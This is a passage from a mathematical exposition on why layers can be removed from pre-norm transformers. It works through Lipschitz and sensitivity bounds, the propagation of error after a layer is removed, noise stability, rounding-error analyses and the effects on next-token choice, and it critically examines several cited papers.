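For an MLP of the form $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, the Lipschitz constant is at most $\|W_2\|_2\|W_1\|_2$. This holds for inputs of any size because the slope of ReLU never exceeds 1. GELU, which Emadi's models use, has a maximum slope of about 1.13, so the bound grows by that factor. The bound can be higher than the true constant. For example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ returns $x$ unchanged, so its constant is 1, but both of its weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, which gives a bound of 2. A gated MLP needs a limit on its input because it multiplies the outputs of two linear maps, so a change in one output is scaled by the size of the other. If its weight matrices have spectral norm 1, the bound is roughly twice the length of the normalised input, or about 130 for an input of length 64.

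The normalisation contributes the factor $\|\gamma\|_\infty/\sigma$, which is at most $\|\gamma\|_\infty/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and shrinks as the spread $\sigma$ (the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates) grows. But removing an earlier layer changes the stream by a finite amount, and for that a derivative at one point isn't enough. For two stream vectors with spreads $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the normalised vectors differ by at most

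$$\frac{2\,\|\gamma\|_\infty}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2}$$

times the difference between the originals. The small factor therefore survives large changes if both streams have a large spread. In an attention sublayer, the token with the smallest spread determines the factor, so an average over tokens is no substitute.

Write $N_1$ and $N_2$ for the normalisation factors before attention and MLP, and $L_A$ and $L_M$ for the Lipschitz bounds of the two sublayers. Emadi's bound for a whole pre-norm layer is

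$$(1 + N_1L_A)(1 + N_2L_M).$$

Each 1 comes from a skip connection. For the update alone, which claim 2 concerns, the same steps give this product minus 1. If the weights, the gains and $\varepsilon$ have common limits across layers, the same bound holds at every depth, so the bound by itself doesn't explain why late layers would differ from early ones, and the difference has to come from $\sigma$.

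For a single sublayer with negligible $\varepsilon$, multiplying the stream, and therefore $\sigma$, by 10 doesn't change the normalised input or the output, so the derivative becomes exactly ten times smaller. Comparing an early layer with a late one is less exact because their weights also differ. The gain matters most for attention, where it enters once through the normalisation factor and twice through $B^2$. Doubling all gains therefore cancels an eightfold increase in the stream's spread in the attention-weight pathway, but only a twofold increase in a simple MLP. Srivastava and Kanan found that trained gains grow with depth, especially before the MLPs, so a larger stream alone doesn't establish that a later layer is less sensitive.

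The factor $1/\sigma$ also applies to changes of a fixed size. If the change grows in proportion to the stream, its growth cancels this factor, so a 1% change in a long stream can alter the update as much as a 1% change in a short one. A derivative near zero therefore supports removing an earlier layer only if that layer's update is short compared with the stream.

### One layer in numbers

Take a layer of width 4,096 with 32 heads of size 128. Set all spectral norms, the gains and the temperature to 1, the biases to 0 and the input bound $B$ to 1. The normalised vectors then have length at most 64. With $\theta = 1$, the attention bound is

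$$32\left(1 + \frac{2\cdot 4096}{\sqrt{128}}\right) \approx 32 \times 725 \approx 23{,}200.$$

The value pathway contributes only 32 of this. Even if every token in every head had a top weight of 0.9, so that $\theta = 0.36$, the bound would still be about 8,400.

The normalisation factor changes the result far more. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the worst case multiplies the attention bound by 316, while a stream with a standard deviation of 10 multiplies it by 0.1. For a simple ReLU MLP, and with the same spread before both sublayers, the bounds are as follows:

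| Bound on the sensitivity of | Worst-case stream | Stream with standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 316 | 0.1 |
| Attention, from the stream | 7.3 million | 2,320 |
| MLP, from the stream | 316 | 0.1 |
| The layer's whole update | 2.3 billion | 2,550 |

The MLP bound in the right-hand column supports claim 2 for that sublayer, because a change in the MLP's input changes its output by at most a tenth as much. Attention would need a standard deviation of 232,000 for the same guarantee.

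A bound of 2,320 excludes very little. Each head's output has length at most 64, so the combined output of 32 heads has length at most $64\sqrt{32} \approx 362$, and two such outputs can differ by at most 724. The sensitivity bound improves on this only for changes to the stream smaller than $724/2320 \approx 0.31$. A stream with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 has length 640, so such a change is less than 0.05% of the stream's length. For any larger change the bound is vacuous, because it allows a larger difference than the layer could produce.

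Part of the excess comes from the proof. Emadi adds the heads' bounds, but the heads write to separate coordinates before $W_O$ combines them, so one can instead take the square root of the sum of their squares. That reduces 23,200 to $\sqrt{32} \times 725 \approx 4{,}100$.

No bound based only on the norms of the weight matrices and normalised tokens can be much less than half of 4,100. Kim and colleagues' construction, with a limit on token size added, shows this. One token has a normalised vector of zero, which LayerNorm produces when all coordinates of the stream are equal. Half of the other tokens are at a vector $v$ of length 64 and half are at $-v$. If the weight matrices have norm 1 and align with $v$, the sensitivity is close to 362 per head and 2,050 for 32 identical heads. LayerNorm's own derivative also reaches 316 at the zero token, so the two worst cases can occur together.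 But they require coordinates that agree to within a few thousandths, and the coordinates of a stream with a standard deviation of 10 differ by far more than that.

The rest of the excess comes from assuming that every input points in the direction that the weights stretch most. Suppose instead that each head's matrices keep 128 directions at full length and discard the others, and that the inputs point in random directions. The queries, keys and values then have a typical length of $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$ instead of 64. The attention-weight pathway falls from 724 to 22.6 per head, and the bound for the sublayer from 4,100 to about 134. With a standard deviation of 10, the sublayer figure is about 13. These are estimates for random inputs, not guarantees, and training is likely to align queries and keys with the inputs they receive.

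The bound by Castin and colleagues is larger still for the same layer because it measures total change. With $R = 64$ and 1,000 tokens, it gives about 19,800 for a single masked head, compared with Emadi's 725. The ratio of 27 is close to $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, so most of the difference comes from the choice of norm. The bound that does not depend on $n$ has more than 300 digits.

For one model and one text, the spectral norm of the Jacobian can be computed directly. Castin and colleagues did this with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose until the vector settles on the most sensitive direction. This avoids storing the Jacobian, which would have almost 6 billion entries for 100 tokens of width 768. They differentiated with respect to the normalised input, which suits a study of attention. For claim 2, the derivative should be that of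 the layer's whole update with respect to the unnormalised stream, which automatically includes the factor $1/\sigma$.

### Average sensitivity to finite noise

Even if the derivative is small on every text in a sample, a finite change to the input can still change the output a lot. In the three-token example with $s = 100$, the slope is about 0.00002 at both $x = 0.2$ and $x = -0.2$. Between these points the output falls from almost 100 to almost $-100$, because the token's attention switches from one neighbour to the other.

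Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, study finite random changes instead. They draw an input $X$ with independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1 and make a noisy copy, $Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is fresh noise from the same distribution. The noise stability of a function is

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\,f(Y)].$$

For $f(x) = x$ this equals $\rho$. One can convert it to an average change with the identity

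$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(X)-f(Y))^2\right] = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[f(X)^2] - \mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)\right).$$

Haris and colleagues derive the exact value for ReLU:

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(\mathrm{ReLU}) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\right).$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ the stability is 0.304, and the mean squared change in the output is 0.39 times that in the input. For very small noise this ratio approaches one half, since ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The worst-case ratio is 1. The average and worst case therefore differ by a modest factor for ReLU, but they can differ widely for attention.

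If the product of the query and key matrices is the identity, a random high-dimensional token has a much higher score with itself than with any other token, so each token attends only to itself. Attention is then a linear map whose stability is proportional to $\rho$. If the product is a random matrix, each token attends to a single, randomly chosen token. Noise can change which token is chosen, so the stability is also multiplied by $s(\rho)$, the probability that the choice stays the same. (The formula in the published theorem for this case omits the random matrix, apparently by mistake.) With two tokens and $\rho = 0.9$, the choice stays the same in 80% of cases, so the stability is 0.72 instead of 0.9. The derivative would not reflect this loss almost anywhere, because the attention weights are nearly constant between switches.

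These results apply to sublayers in isolation. Haris and colleagues include residual connections, normalisation and attention masks in their experiments, but not in their theory. Without normalisation there is no factor $1/\sigma$, and assuming that inputs have variance 1 removes the difference in input scale between early and late layers. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect late layers to be less sensitive.

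The extension to several layers needs more care. It treats the stability of one ReLU layer as the input correlation for the next, and reaches a limit near 0.2 from any starting point. But two identical inputs should keep a correlation of 1, and the formula gives 0.5 after one layer. The drop occurs because ReLU halves the mean square of its input. Dividing the stability by one half gives a proper cosine. With this correction, a starting correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61 after one layer and approaches 1 over many.

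Training can also change noise stability considerably. Haris and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token on Wikipedia text, and the ordinary models became less stable as they trained. Models whose training objective rewarded stability stayed stable and reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps. Results for random weights therefore don't reliably show how sensitive a trained layer is.

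Anyone who applies the measure to a pre-norm model also has to choose whether to apply it to the stream or to the layer's update. Suppose the stream has variance 100, the layer adds an uncorrelated update of variance 1, and a stream and its noisy copy have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation after the layer is 0.891 if the noise changes the update so much that the two updates are uncorrelated, and 0.901 if the noise doesn't change the update at all. This difference is so small that a test of claim 2 has to compare the updates themselves.

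## Carrying the effect of a removed layer through to the output

Deleting a layer takes its update out of the residual stream, and every later sublayer then works on a changed input. Let $u$ be the missing update. Let $x_k$ be the stream that enters the $k$-th later sublayer in the intact model, and $y_k$ the stream that enters it after the removal. Right after the removed layer the two differ by exactly $u$. If sublayer $k$ computes its output with the function $s_k$, the difference $e_k = x_k - y_k$ develops as

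$$e_{k+1} = e_k + s_k(x_k) - s_k(y_k).$$

Let the gain $g_k$ be a Lipschitz constant of $s_k$, taken with respect to the unnormalised stream, on a set that contains both $x_k$ and $y_k$. It depends on the weights and the spread of the stream, as in the bounds on a single layer. The two outputs then differ by at most $g_k\|e_k\|$, and so the final difference satisfies

$$\|e_{\mathrm{out}}\| \le \|u\| \prod_k (1 + g_k).$$

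The bound starts from the removed layer's actual update, so the layer doesn't have to be close to the identity. But the gains must hold over a finite distance, so Jacobians measured in the intact model aren't enough.

The argument extends to several removed layers. At each of them the intact stream gains an update and the pruned stream gains nothing, so the difference grows by at most the length of that update. Writing $u_m$ for the update of removed layer $m$, one gets

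$$\|e_{\mathrm{out}}\| \le \sum_m \|u_m\| \prod_{k \text{ after } m} (1 + g_k),$$

where the product covers the remaining sublayers. One can measure every $u_m$ in the intact model, because it is the intact stream that receives them.

### Worked cases

Suppose 32 sublayers follow the removed layer and each has a gain of 0.05. The difference caused by the removal can then grow by a factor of at most $1.05^{32} \approx 4.8$. If the missing update was 5% as long as the stream at that point, and the stream doubles in length by the end, the final difference is at most 12% of the final stream's length, which turns the stream by at most 7 degrees.

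Now let the gain fall with depth as $1/j$, from sublayer 17 to sublayer 32. The product telescopes:

$$\prod_{j=17}^{32}\left(1+\frac1j\right) = \frac{18}{17}\cdot\frac{19}{18}\cdots\frac{33}{32} = \frac{33}{17} \approx 1.94.$$

The factor of 1.94 should be compared with the growth of the stream. Gains like these arise when the weights are similar at every depth and the stream's length grows in proportion to $j$. The stream then also becomes 1.94 times as long, so the difference relative to the stream never exceeds its value right after the removal. If the stream's length grows only as $\sqrt j$, the stream becomes 1.39 times as long, and the natural gain is $1/\sqrt j$. The product over the same sixteen sublayers is then about 20, so the bound allows the relative difference to grow fourteenfold.

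Worst-case gains make the bound vacuous. An attention sublayer of width 4,096 with spectral norms of 1 had a worst-case gain of about 7 million. Over 32 layers, counting only the attention sublayers, the product is about $10^{220}$, so the bound far exceeds any possible distance between two streams in the model. Assuming that every token's stream has a standard deviation of 10 lowers the gain to 2,320 and the product to about $10^{108}$, but the bound is still vacuous.

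A cruder argument gives a limit about a hundred orders of magnitude smaller than the exponential one. In the same example, two outputs of the attention sublayer differ by at most 724 and two outputs of the MLP by at most 128, whatever their inputs. Each layer therefore adds at most 852 to the difference, and 32 layers add at most about 27,000. This limit doesn't show that the removal is safe either, because it is far larger than the length of the stream, which is 640 for a standard deviation of 10. One can use the lower of the two limits at each sublayer.

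Part of the excess comes from the triangle inequality, which allows for the case where every sublayer's response points in the same direction as the existing difference. If each response were perpendicular to the difference, the factor would be $\sqrt{1+g^2}$ instead of $1+g$. The 32 gains of 0.05 would then produce growth of 1.04 rather than 4.8. For gains of $1/\sqrt j$, the growth would fall from 20 to 1.39, which is exactly the growth of the stream.

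### A theorem about skipping one layer

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) needed such a result for the training method in *Efficient Stagewise Pretraining via Progressive Subnetworks*. The method saves computation by training a random subset of the layers at each step and enlarging the subset in stages. They wanted to know why the loss does not jump when a new stage restores skipped layers, which is the reverse of removing them.

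For an input $x$, let $F(x)$ be the final stream of a model with $L$ layers and $F_{-\ell}(x)$ the final stream when the model skips layer $\ell$. Panigrahi and colleagues define the stability of the output with respect to that layer as

$$\Psi_\ell(x) = \|F_{-\ell}(x) - F(x)\|.$$

A small $\Psi_\ell$ means a stable output. The theorem assumes that a disturbance $\eta$ of the final stream raises the loss by at most $\mu\|\eta\|/\|F(x)\|$, for some constant $\mu$. The final normalisation makes this plausible, because it cancels the length of the stream and leaves only relative changes. Averaging over the layers then gives

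$$\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathcal L(F_{-\ell}) - \mathcal L(F) \;\le\; \frac{\mu}{L}\,\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{\sum_\ell \Psi_\ell(x)}{\|F(x)\|}\right],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss. (The published theorem bounds the absolute value of the gap. The proof covers only the direction shown here, which happens to be the one that matters for removal.)

We can infer little about any one layer from an average over layers, because a single layer in a 24-layer model could account for the entire sum. But the assumption also gives a separate bound for each layer, with $\mu\,\Psi_\ell/\|F\|$ on the right-hand side, and a claim about a particular layer should use that bound.

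The constant $\mu$ can be large. For example, a model of width 4,096 might have a final normalisation that produces vectors of length 64, and an output vector of length 1 for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the normalised vector and that token's output vector. A 1% error in the final stream can then change each logit by up to 0.64. The loss depends on the correct token's logit and on a smooth maximum of all the logits, so it can rise by up to 1.28, which multiplies perplexity by 3.6. An error in a typical direction would do much less damage.

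#### Where the gap shrinks and where it stays

The theorem doesn't predict $\Psi_\ell$. To find out how it behaves, Panigrahi and colleagues calculate it for networks of random linear layers, with and without skip connections and normalisation. Up to constant factors, the results are as follows:

| Network | $\Psi_\ell$ | Length of the output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connections and normalisation | $\sqrt{L/\ell}$ | $\sqrt L$ | $1/\sqrt\ell$ |
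| Normalisation only | constant | constant | constant |
| Skip connections only | $2^{(L-1)/2}$ | $2^{L/2}$ | constant |

In the last row, each layer doubles the squared length of the stream and of any error in it. Skipping any layer therefore shifts the output by about 71% of the output's length, regardless of the network's depth. Without skip connections, a random layer replaces its input with an unrelated vector, so skipping the layer changes everything after it.

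The first row resembles a pre-norm transformer at the start of training. Its ratio, $1/\sqrt\ell$, is also roughly the relative update of layer $\ell$ in this network, so the later layers neither amplify nor dampen the relative error. The error changes their outputs in random directions, as in the perpendicular case above. Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that the average gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt L$. But the ratio for a given layer does not depend on $L$, so removing the first layer has as large a relative effect in a deep network as in a shallow one. The average shrinks because a deeper network has more late layers, whose ratios are smaller.

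In an appendix they analyse the opposite extreme, in which all layers have the same weight matrix. With skip connections and normalisation, the stream grows in proportion to depth, $\Psi_\ell$ stays bounded, and the gap shrinks as $1/L$. Every layer soon adds nearly the same vector, so skipping one mostly shortens the stream vector. The final normalisation cancels most of that change, so the effect on the prediction is even smaller than $1/L$ suggests. Without skip connections the gap also shrinks, unlike in the random case, because applying the same matrix one fewer time hardly changes the direction of the result. Without normalisation the gap still need not shrink. For mixtures of random and shared weights, with both skip connections and normalisation, the gap falls roughly as $L^{-0.4}$ in their simulations.

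#### The measurement in BERT-Large

In a trained 24-layer BERT-Large, the stream's length grew roughly linearly with depth, while $\Psi_\ell$ varied only as $(L/\ell)^{0.12}$. (The growth suggests a pre-norm version, although the original BERT is post-norm.) Panigrahi and colleagues divide $\Psi_\ell$ by an output length proportional to $L$ and get a worst-case gap of order $L^{-0.88}$, which applies to the first layer. The average gap over layers would fall as $1/L$.

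The relationship between the gap and the number of layers is inferred from how quantities change along the layers of one model. Confirming it would need models of several depths. The training also favoured the result, because the model ran with one layer missing at each of the 50,000 steps, and ordinary models aren't trained that way. Even so, removing a layer raised the loss on average, so on average the layers still contributed something. The theorem doesn't explain why the loss rose rather than fell.

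With an exponent of 0.12 over 24 layers, skipping the first layer displaced the output only about 1.46 times as much as skipping the last, which weakens the case for singling out late layers. As with the thirty-two equal updates, the stream had grown by the end of the model, so the early update made up a smaller share of it.

### When the stream outgrows the error

Basu (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, measured this dilution directly. The method comes from Lyapunov stability theory, which tracks a single quantity to see whether disturbances of a system die out. Here the quantity is the squared relative error,

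$$V_k = \frac{\|e_k\|^2}{\|x_k\|^2}.$$

If a layer multiplies the length of the error by $\beta$ and the length of the stream by $\alpha$, it multiplies $V$ by $\rho = (\beta/\alpha)^2$. The relative error shrinks whenever the stream grows faster than the error, even if the error itself grows.

Basu disturbed the token embeddings of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, by amounts between 0.1% and 10% and followed the error through the layers. All the ratios $\rho$ between successive layers were below 1, and the largest was 0.96. Since $V$ is squared, that corresponds to a factor of 0.98 in length. The values that Basu lists for five layers, converted to lengths, are:

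| Layer (counting from 0) | Growth of the stream | Growth of the error | Change in relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| 11 | 2.15 | 1.68 | 0.78 |

The error became shorter in only one of these layers. It grew in the other four, most of all in layer 0, but the stream grew more. Worst-case gains would allow far more growth. Basu estimates them at 300 to 13,000 per sublayer, and even a gain of 300 per layer would allow an error to grow by a factor of $10^{30}$ over 12 layers. The measured disturbances evidently didn't point in the most sensitive directions.

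One of Basu's theorems gives a sufficient condition for the relative error to shrink. Let $r$ be the relative update, $c$ its cosine with the stream and $g$ the gain. The stream grows by $\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}$ and the error by at most $1+g$, so the relative error shrinks if

$$1 + g < \sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}.$$

With $r = 0.2$, the gain must stay below 0.02 if the update is perpendicular, but it may reach 0.11 if $c = 0.5$. A proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof, has checked the theorem. But the condition needs a value for $g$, and Basu measures the error's growth instead of deriving it from the weights. The contraction in GPT-2 Small was therefore observed only for particular disturbances and isn't guaranteed for others. A missing update may well be a harder case than an artificial disturbance, since training would tend to make later layers sensitive to what earlier ones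 write.

#### The tighter bound

If every layer adds a fresh error of at most $q$ to $V$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $\rho < 1$, the total after $n$ layers is at most

$$q\,(1 + \rho + \dots + \rho^{n-1}) = q\,\frac{1-\rho^n}{1-\rho}.$$

The naive bound adds the per-layer errors, giving $nq$. Basu reports that the geometric bound is 23 times tighter in GPT-2 Small. This formula can't produce that factor if both bounds use the same $q$ and the model's 12 layers. With $\rho = 0.96$, the geometric bound is $9.7q$, and the naive bound of $12q$ is only about a quarter larger. Even $\rho = 0$, where each layer removes all earlier errors, would make the bound only 12 times tighter. The limit for infinitely many layers, $q/(1-\rho) = 25q$, is looser than the naive sum. Anyone citing the factor of 23 should therefore state which per-layer errors and contraction factors were used to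 calculate it.

#### Stability and damage across five models

Basu then zeroed half of the weights in each of five models, choosing them with a simple score based on weight size, and compared the damage with the measured contraction. Four of the models are ordinary transformers, and the fifth, LFM2-2.6B, mixes convolution and attention layers.

| Model | Transitions that shrink the relative error | Largest $\rho$ | Perplexity after pruning, as a multiple |
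|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 11 | 0.96 | 120 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 23 | 2.05 | 122 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 19 of 29 | 1.12 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 of 31 | 1.14 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 35 | 1.33 | 42,922 |

The only model that shrinks errors at every layer was damaged far more than two models that amplify them in many layers. GPT-2 Medium had the highest $\rho$ but about the same damage as GPT-2 Small. Basu concludes that stability is necessary but not sufficient for tolerating compression. The table doesn't support "necessary", because the two least damaged models both have layers with $\rho$ above 1.

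Basu also fitted a formula that combines the share of amplifying layers, the largest $\rho$ and the model's width. It ranks these five models correctly, but this is a weak test because there are only five models and the formula has a fitted constant. The formula predicted that a sixth model, TinyLlama, would have the least damage, but it came third.

Contraction fails in part because it describes only what a layer does to errors that reach it, not how large an error comes from damaging the layer itself. Layer 0 of GPT-2 Small halves the relative error of its input, a larger reduction than in any other layer in the list. Yet heavily compressing just the first matrix in that layer's MLP raised perplexity from 23 to about 460,000.

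The same problem affects Basu's estimate of how much error each layer can tolerate. An error in an early layer has more contracting layers ahead of it, so the theory assigns early layers the highest tolerance. They also suffered the most from compression. The rank correlation between predicted tolerance and damage was 0.85, which Basu counts as support for the theory, but a useful prediction of tolerance would have made it negative. (Basu does note that the extreme sensitivity of the early layers distorts this figure.)

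These results show that contraction alone is a poor basis for predicting damage. The prediction also has to account for the length of the missing update and the direction in which it moves the output. The results don't refute the removal bound, because zeroing weights disturbs all layers at once, while removing a layer introduces one known disturbance.

### Rounding errors and depth

Computers store numbers with limited digits, so every sublayer introduces a small rounding error, which later sublayers carry along as they would a missing update. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, bound the total error for a pre-norm transformer with one attention head per layer. They divide each coordinate's error by the size of that coordinate and take the largest result.

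For attention without normalisation, their bound contains the factor

$$1 + \frac{4}{\sqrt d}\,M\,\max_t\|x_t\|^2,$$

where $d$ is the width, the $x_t$ are the input tokens and $M$ depends only on the query and key matrices. Ten times longer tokens make the second term a hundred times larger. In a test with identity matrices and inputs of increasing length, the actual errors grew with the square of the length as well. RMSNorm with gains of 1 sets $\|x_t\|^2$ to $d$ for every token, so the factor becomes $1 + 4\sqrt d\,M$. The input scale has disappeared from it.

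The bound still depends on depth. For $L$ layers, Budzinskiy and colleagues multiply together the attention factors of all layers and then multiply the result by $9^L$. The 9 comes from a layer's two sublayers, which each contribute a factor of 3. Of that 3, 1 accounts for the error already in the stream and 2 for RMSNorm, which can double a coordinate's relative error. In single precision, rounding changes a number by up to $6\times10^{-8}$ of its value. The product $9^L \times 6\times10^{-8}$ exceeds 1 at the eighth layer, so the bound is vacuous there even before the other factors are included.

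This bound also includes the full relative error of an update, even if the update is only 5% as long as the stream it is added to. Weighting the error by the update's share of the sum would make the growth per layer much smaller in late layers. Budzinskiy and colleagues acknowledge that they generously overestimate the base of the exponential.

Simulations show how much the bound can overestimate the error. One simulation ran small transformers of 40 identical layers with random weights 5,000 times, rounding intermediate results to a fixed number of digits. The mean error grew almost exponentially with depth, but a few runs with huge errors dominated it, and the median was orders of magnitude lower. Another test scaled up the product of the query and key matrices. The error grew roughly in proportion to the scaling factor at 10 layers and roughly with its square at 20 layers, whereas the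 bound allows growth up to the 10th and 20th powers, respectively.

*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2025) gives a bound for rounding errors that has the same form as the one for several removed layers. It sums the rounding errors of all layers, each multiplied by $(1+\rho_k)$ for every later layer $k$. Baek's $\rho_k$ is the spectral norm of the update's Jacobian, and the result requires $\rho_k < 1$.

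Baek measures errors relative to the stream, and for relative errors $(1+\rho_k)$ is only an approximation, as the paper states. The rigorous factor is

$$\frac{1+\rho_k}{1-\rho_k},$$

because a linearised layer could stretch the error by $1+\rho_k$ while shrinking the stream by $1-\rho_k$. With 32 sublayers and $\rho_k = 0.05$, the rigorous product is about 25, compared with 4.8 for the approximation. The removal bound avoids this problem by bounding the absolute difference first. One can then divide by the measured length of the final stream, and the bound holds for gains above 1 too.

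Baek also examines the case in which normalisation fails to remove the input scale. When the stream's variance is very small, the constant $\varepsilon$ dominates LayerNorm's denominator. For example, if $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and the coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.001, their standard deviation after normalisation is 0.30. Doubling the input raises it to 0.53, so the output still depends strongly on the input scale.

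The experiments in the 2025 version used a small image classifier. Baek's error predictor correlated at 0.98 with the measured error on a logarithmic scale, but only when multiplied by the rounding unit of the number format. Without that factor, the correlation was −0.26, so most of the agreement came from knowing which of two number formats the model used. The predictor also left out the effect of later layers.

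The published version of *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) accounts for the effect of later layers and tests this on GPT-2. Including later layers improved the prediction of the output error in 17 of 18 runs, which supports the general form of the bound. But the average rank correlation was only 0.36 when ranking individual layers by their contribution, and choosing which layer to remove depends on that ranking.

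### From the final stream to the next token

A model applies softmax to its logits to get next-token probabilities. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, compare how pruning changes the hidden states, the logits and the probabilities. They ran Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on its own text, replaced one layer at a time with its pruned version, and computed the cosine similarity between the original and changed vectors. Except at the first and last layers, the hidden states stayed very similar. So did the logits, but the probabilities often changed a lot.

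He et al. obtained the logits by applying the output matrix directly to the stream after the changed layer, so their measurement leaves out the later layers' effect on the difference. It covers only the last step, from a given change in the stream to the resulting change in the probabilities.

The small-angle approximation used for Block Influence is also used for hidden states and logits. Under this approximation, a perpendicular change of 10% lowers the cosine only to 0.995. Suppose the logits have a typical size of 5. A 10% change then moves each of them by about 0.5. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits, so it typically changes by a factor of about 2, which is a substantial change in the prediction even though the cosine is still 0.995.

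He et al. attribute the larger changes to softmax, which they say amplifies the disturbance. That is right if changes are measured by cosine. But if no logit changes by more than $\delta$, the absolute changes in all the probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, which follows from Emadi's formula for softmax with a temperature of 1. The apparent amplification comes largely from measuring changes relative to the length of the logit vector, which includes any constant shared by all the logits, and softmax ignores that constant. For example, adding 100 to every logit would push the cosine between two logit vectors close to 1 without changing any probability.

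#### Two logits 0.01 apart

A tiny change in probability can change the generated text. Suppose two tokens have logits of 5.00 and 4.99 and all others have negligible probability. The two tokens then have probabilities of 50.25% and 49.75%. If removing a layer raises the second logit by 0.02, their probabilities swap. The loss changes by at most 0.01, which would barely show in a test based on average loss. But a model that always writes the most probable token now writes a different one, and it conditions all later tokens on that choice.

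The gap between the top two logits must exceed twice the largest change in any logit to rule out such a switch. In the earlier example, with normalised streams of length 64 and output vectors of length 1, a gap of 0.01 requires a relative error below 0.008%. No realistic removal bound comes near that. A gap of 5 requires an error below about 4%, which the bound could meet if the gains are small and the missing update is short. A guarantee about the chosen token can therefore cover confident predictions but not near-ties.

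A switch between two equally probable tokens is often harmless, since either may continue the text sensibly. If the model samples at random from its probabilities, the change in the example alters its choice in only about one case in 200. But the risk of a difference grows with the length of the text. If each token has a 1% chance of differing from the intact model's choice, independently of the others, a 300-token text has about a 95% chance of containing at least one difference. A multiple-choice answer requires only one decision, so its risk stays at 1%.

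This fits what He and colleagues found in Mistral-7B-Instruct, where removing eight attention sublayers left the average multiple-choice score at about 70 but lowered the average on generation tasks from 22 to 13. The tasks also differ in other ways, since a wrong intermediate step can ruin a long calculation, while lucky guesses earn credit on a multiple-choice test.

Swaps between plausible words with nearly equal probabilities don't explain the worst failures. With eight attention sublayers removed, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct began its answer to a word problem with "Let's denote the number of clips" and then produced fragments and long strings of digits. The probabilities must have become badly wrong at some point, and each nonsensical token then became part of the input for the next one.

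Running the pruned model twice can separate the two effects. In the first run, it reads text that the intact model wrote, which allows a comparison of the two models' probabilities at every position. In the second, it continues from its own output. If the probabilities agree closely in the first run but the texts still drift apart in the second, accumulation causes the drift. If the probabilities already disagree in the first run, the missing update has changed the prediction directly.

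## Checking the assumptions in a trained model

Some of the quantities in the bounds depend only on the model, and others depend on the text as well. Weight norms and gains stay fixed once training ends, so a limit computed from them holds for every input. The length of the stream, the directions of the updates and the derivatives change from text to text, and a measured value covers only the texts in the sample. The results so far rest on these assumptions:

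| Assumption | How to measure it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight matrices have moderate norms | Largest singular value of each matrix, gains included | The limit $U$ on a layer's update, and the sensitivity bounds |
| Weights and gains are similar at all depths | The same numbers, compared across layers | The step from a longer stream to weaker late layers |
| Every token's stream has a large spread | Standard deviation $\sigma$ of its coordinates before each sublayer | The small factor $1/\sigma$ |
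| Updates have similar lengths and do not line up | Length of each update, its cosine with the stream and with other updates | The growth rates of the stream, and Xie and colleagues' theorem on independent Gaussian updates |
| The update barely responds to the stream | Norm of the update's Jacobian $J_u$ | Claim 2 |
| Gains hold over the distance that a removal moves the stream | Change in output divided by change in input, between the intact and the pruned stream | The removal bound |

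### Weight norms and gains

The power method that Castin and colleagues used for Jacobians also finds the spectral norm of a weight matrix $W$. Each round multiplies a unit vector $v$ by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, and rescales the result to unit length for the next round. The length of $Wv$ rises towards the spectral norm. For the matrix with rows $(3,4)$ and $(0,0)$, starting from $(1,0)$ gives 3 in the first round and the exact value, 5, in the second. Stopping early understates the norm, so a guarantee should use a full singular value decomposition, which is practical for matrices with a few thousand rows.

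Multiplying the gains $\gamma$ into the next matrix $W$ before taking the norm can give a tighter bound. Most bounds instead multiply the norm of $W$ by the largest gain, which assumes that $W$ and the gains are largest in the same direction. With $W = \mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ and $\gamma = (10,1)$, that product is 100, but $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ has norm 10.

With LayerNorm one can also ignore a direction. Subtracting the mean makes the coordinates sum to zero, so after the gains the output never varies along $(1/\gamma_1, \dots, 1/\gamma_d)$. For gains of $(2,1)$ the output is $(2,-1)$ or $(-2,1)$, and both are perpendicular to $(0.5, 1)$. However strongly $W$ stretches that direction, the sublayer does not become more sensitive. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, found the direction in all nine LayerNorm models they tested and in none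 of five RMSNorm models. (They compared randomly initialised copies, whose gains normally all equal 1, so the test mainly confirms that LayerNorm subtracts the mean. The algebra covers trained gains too.)

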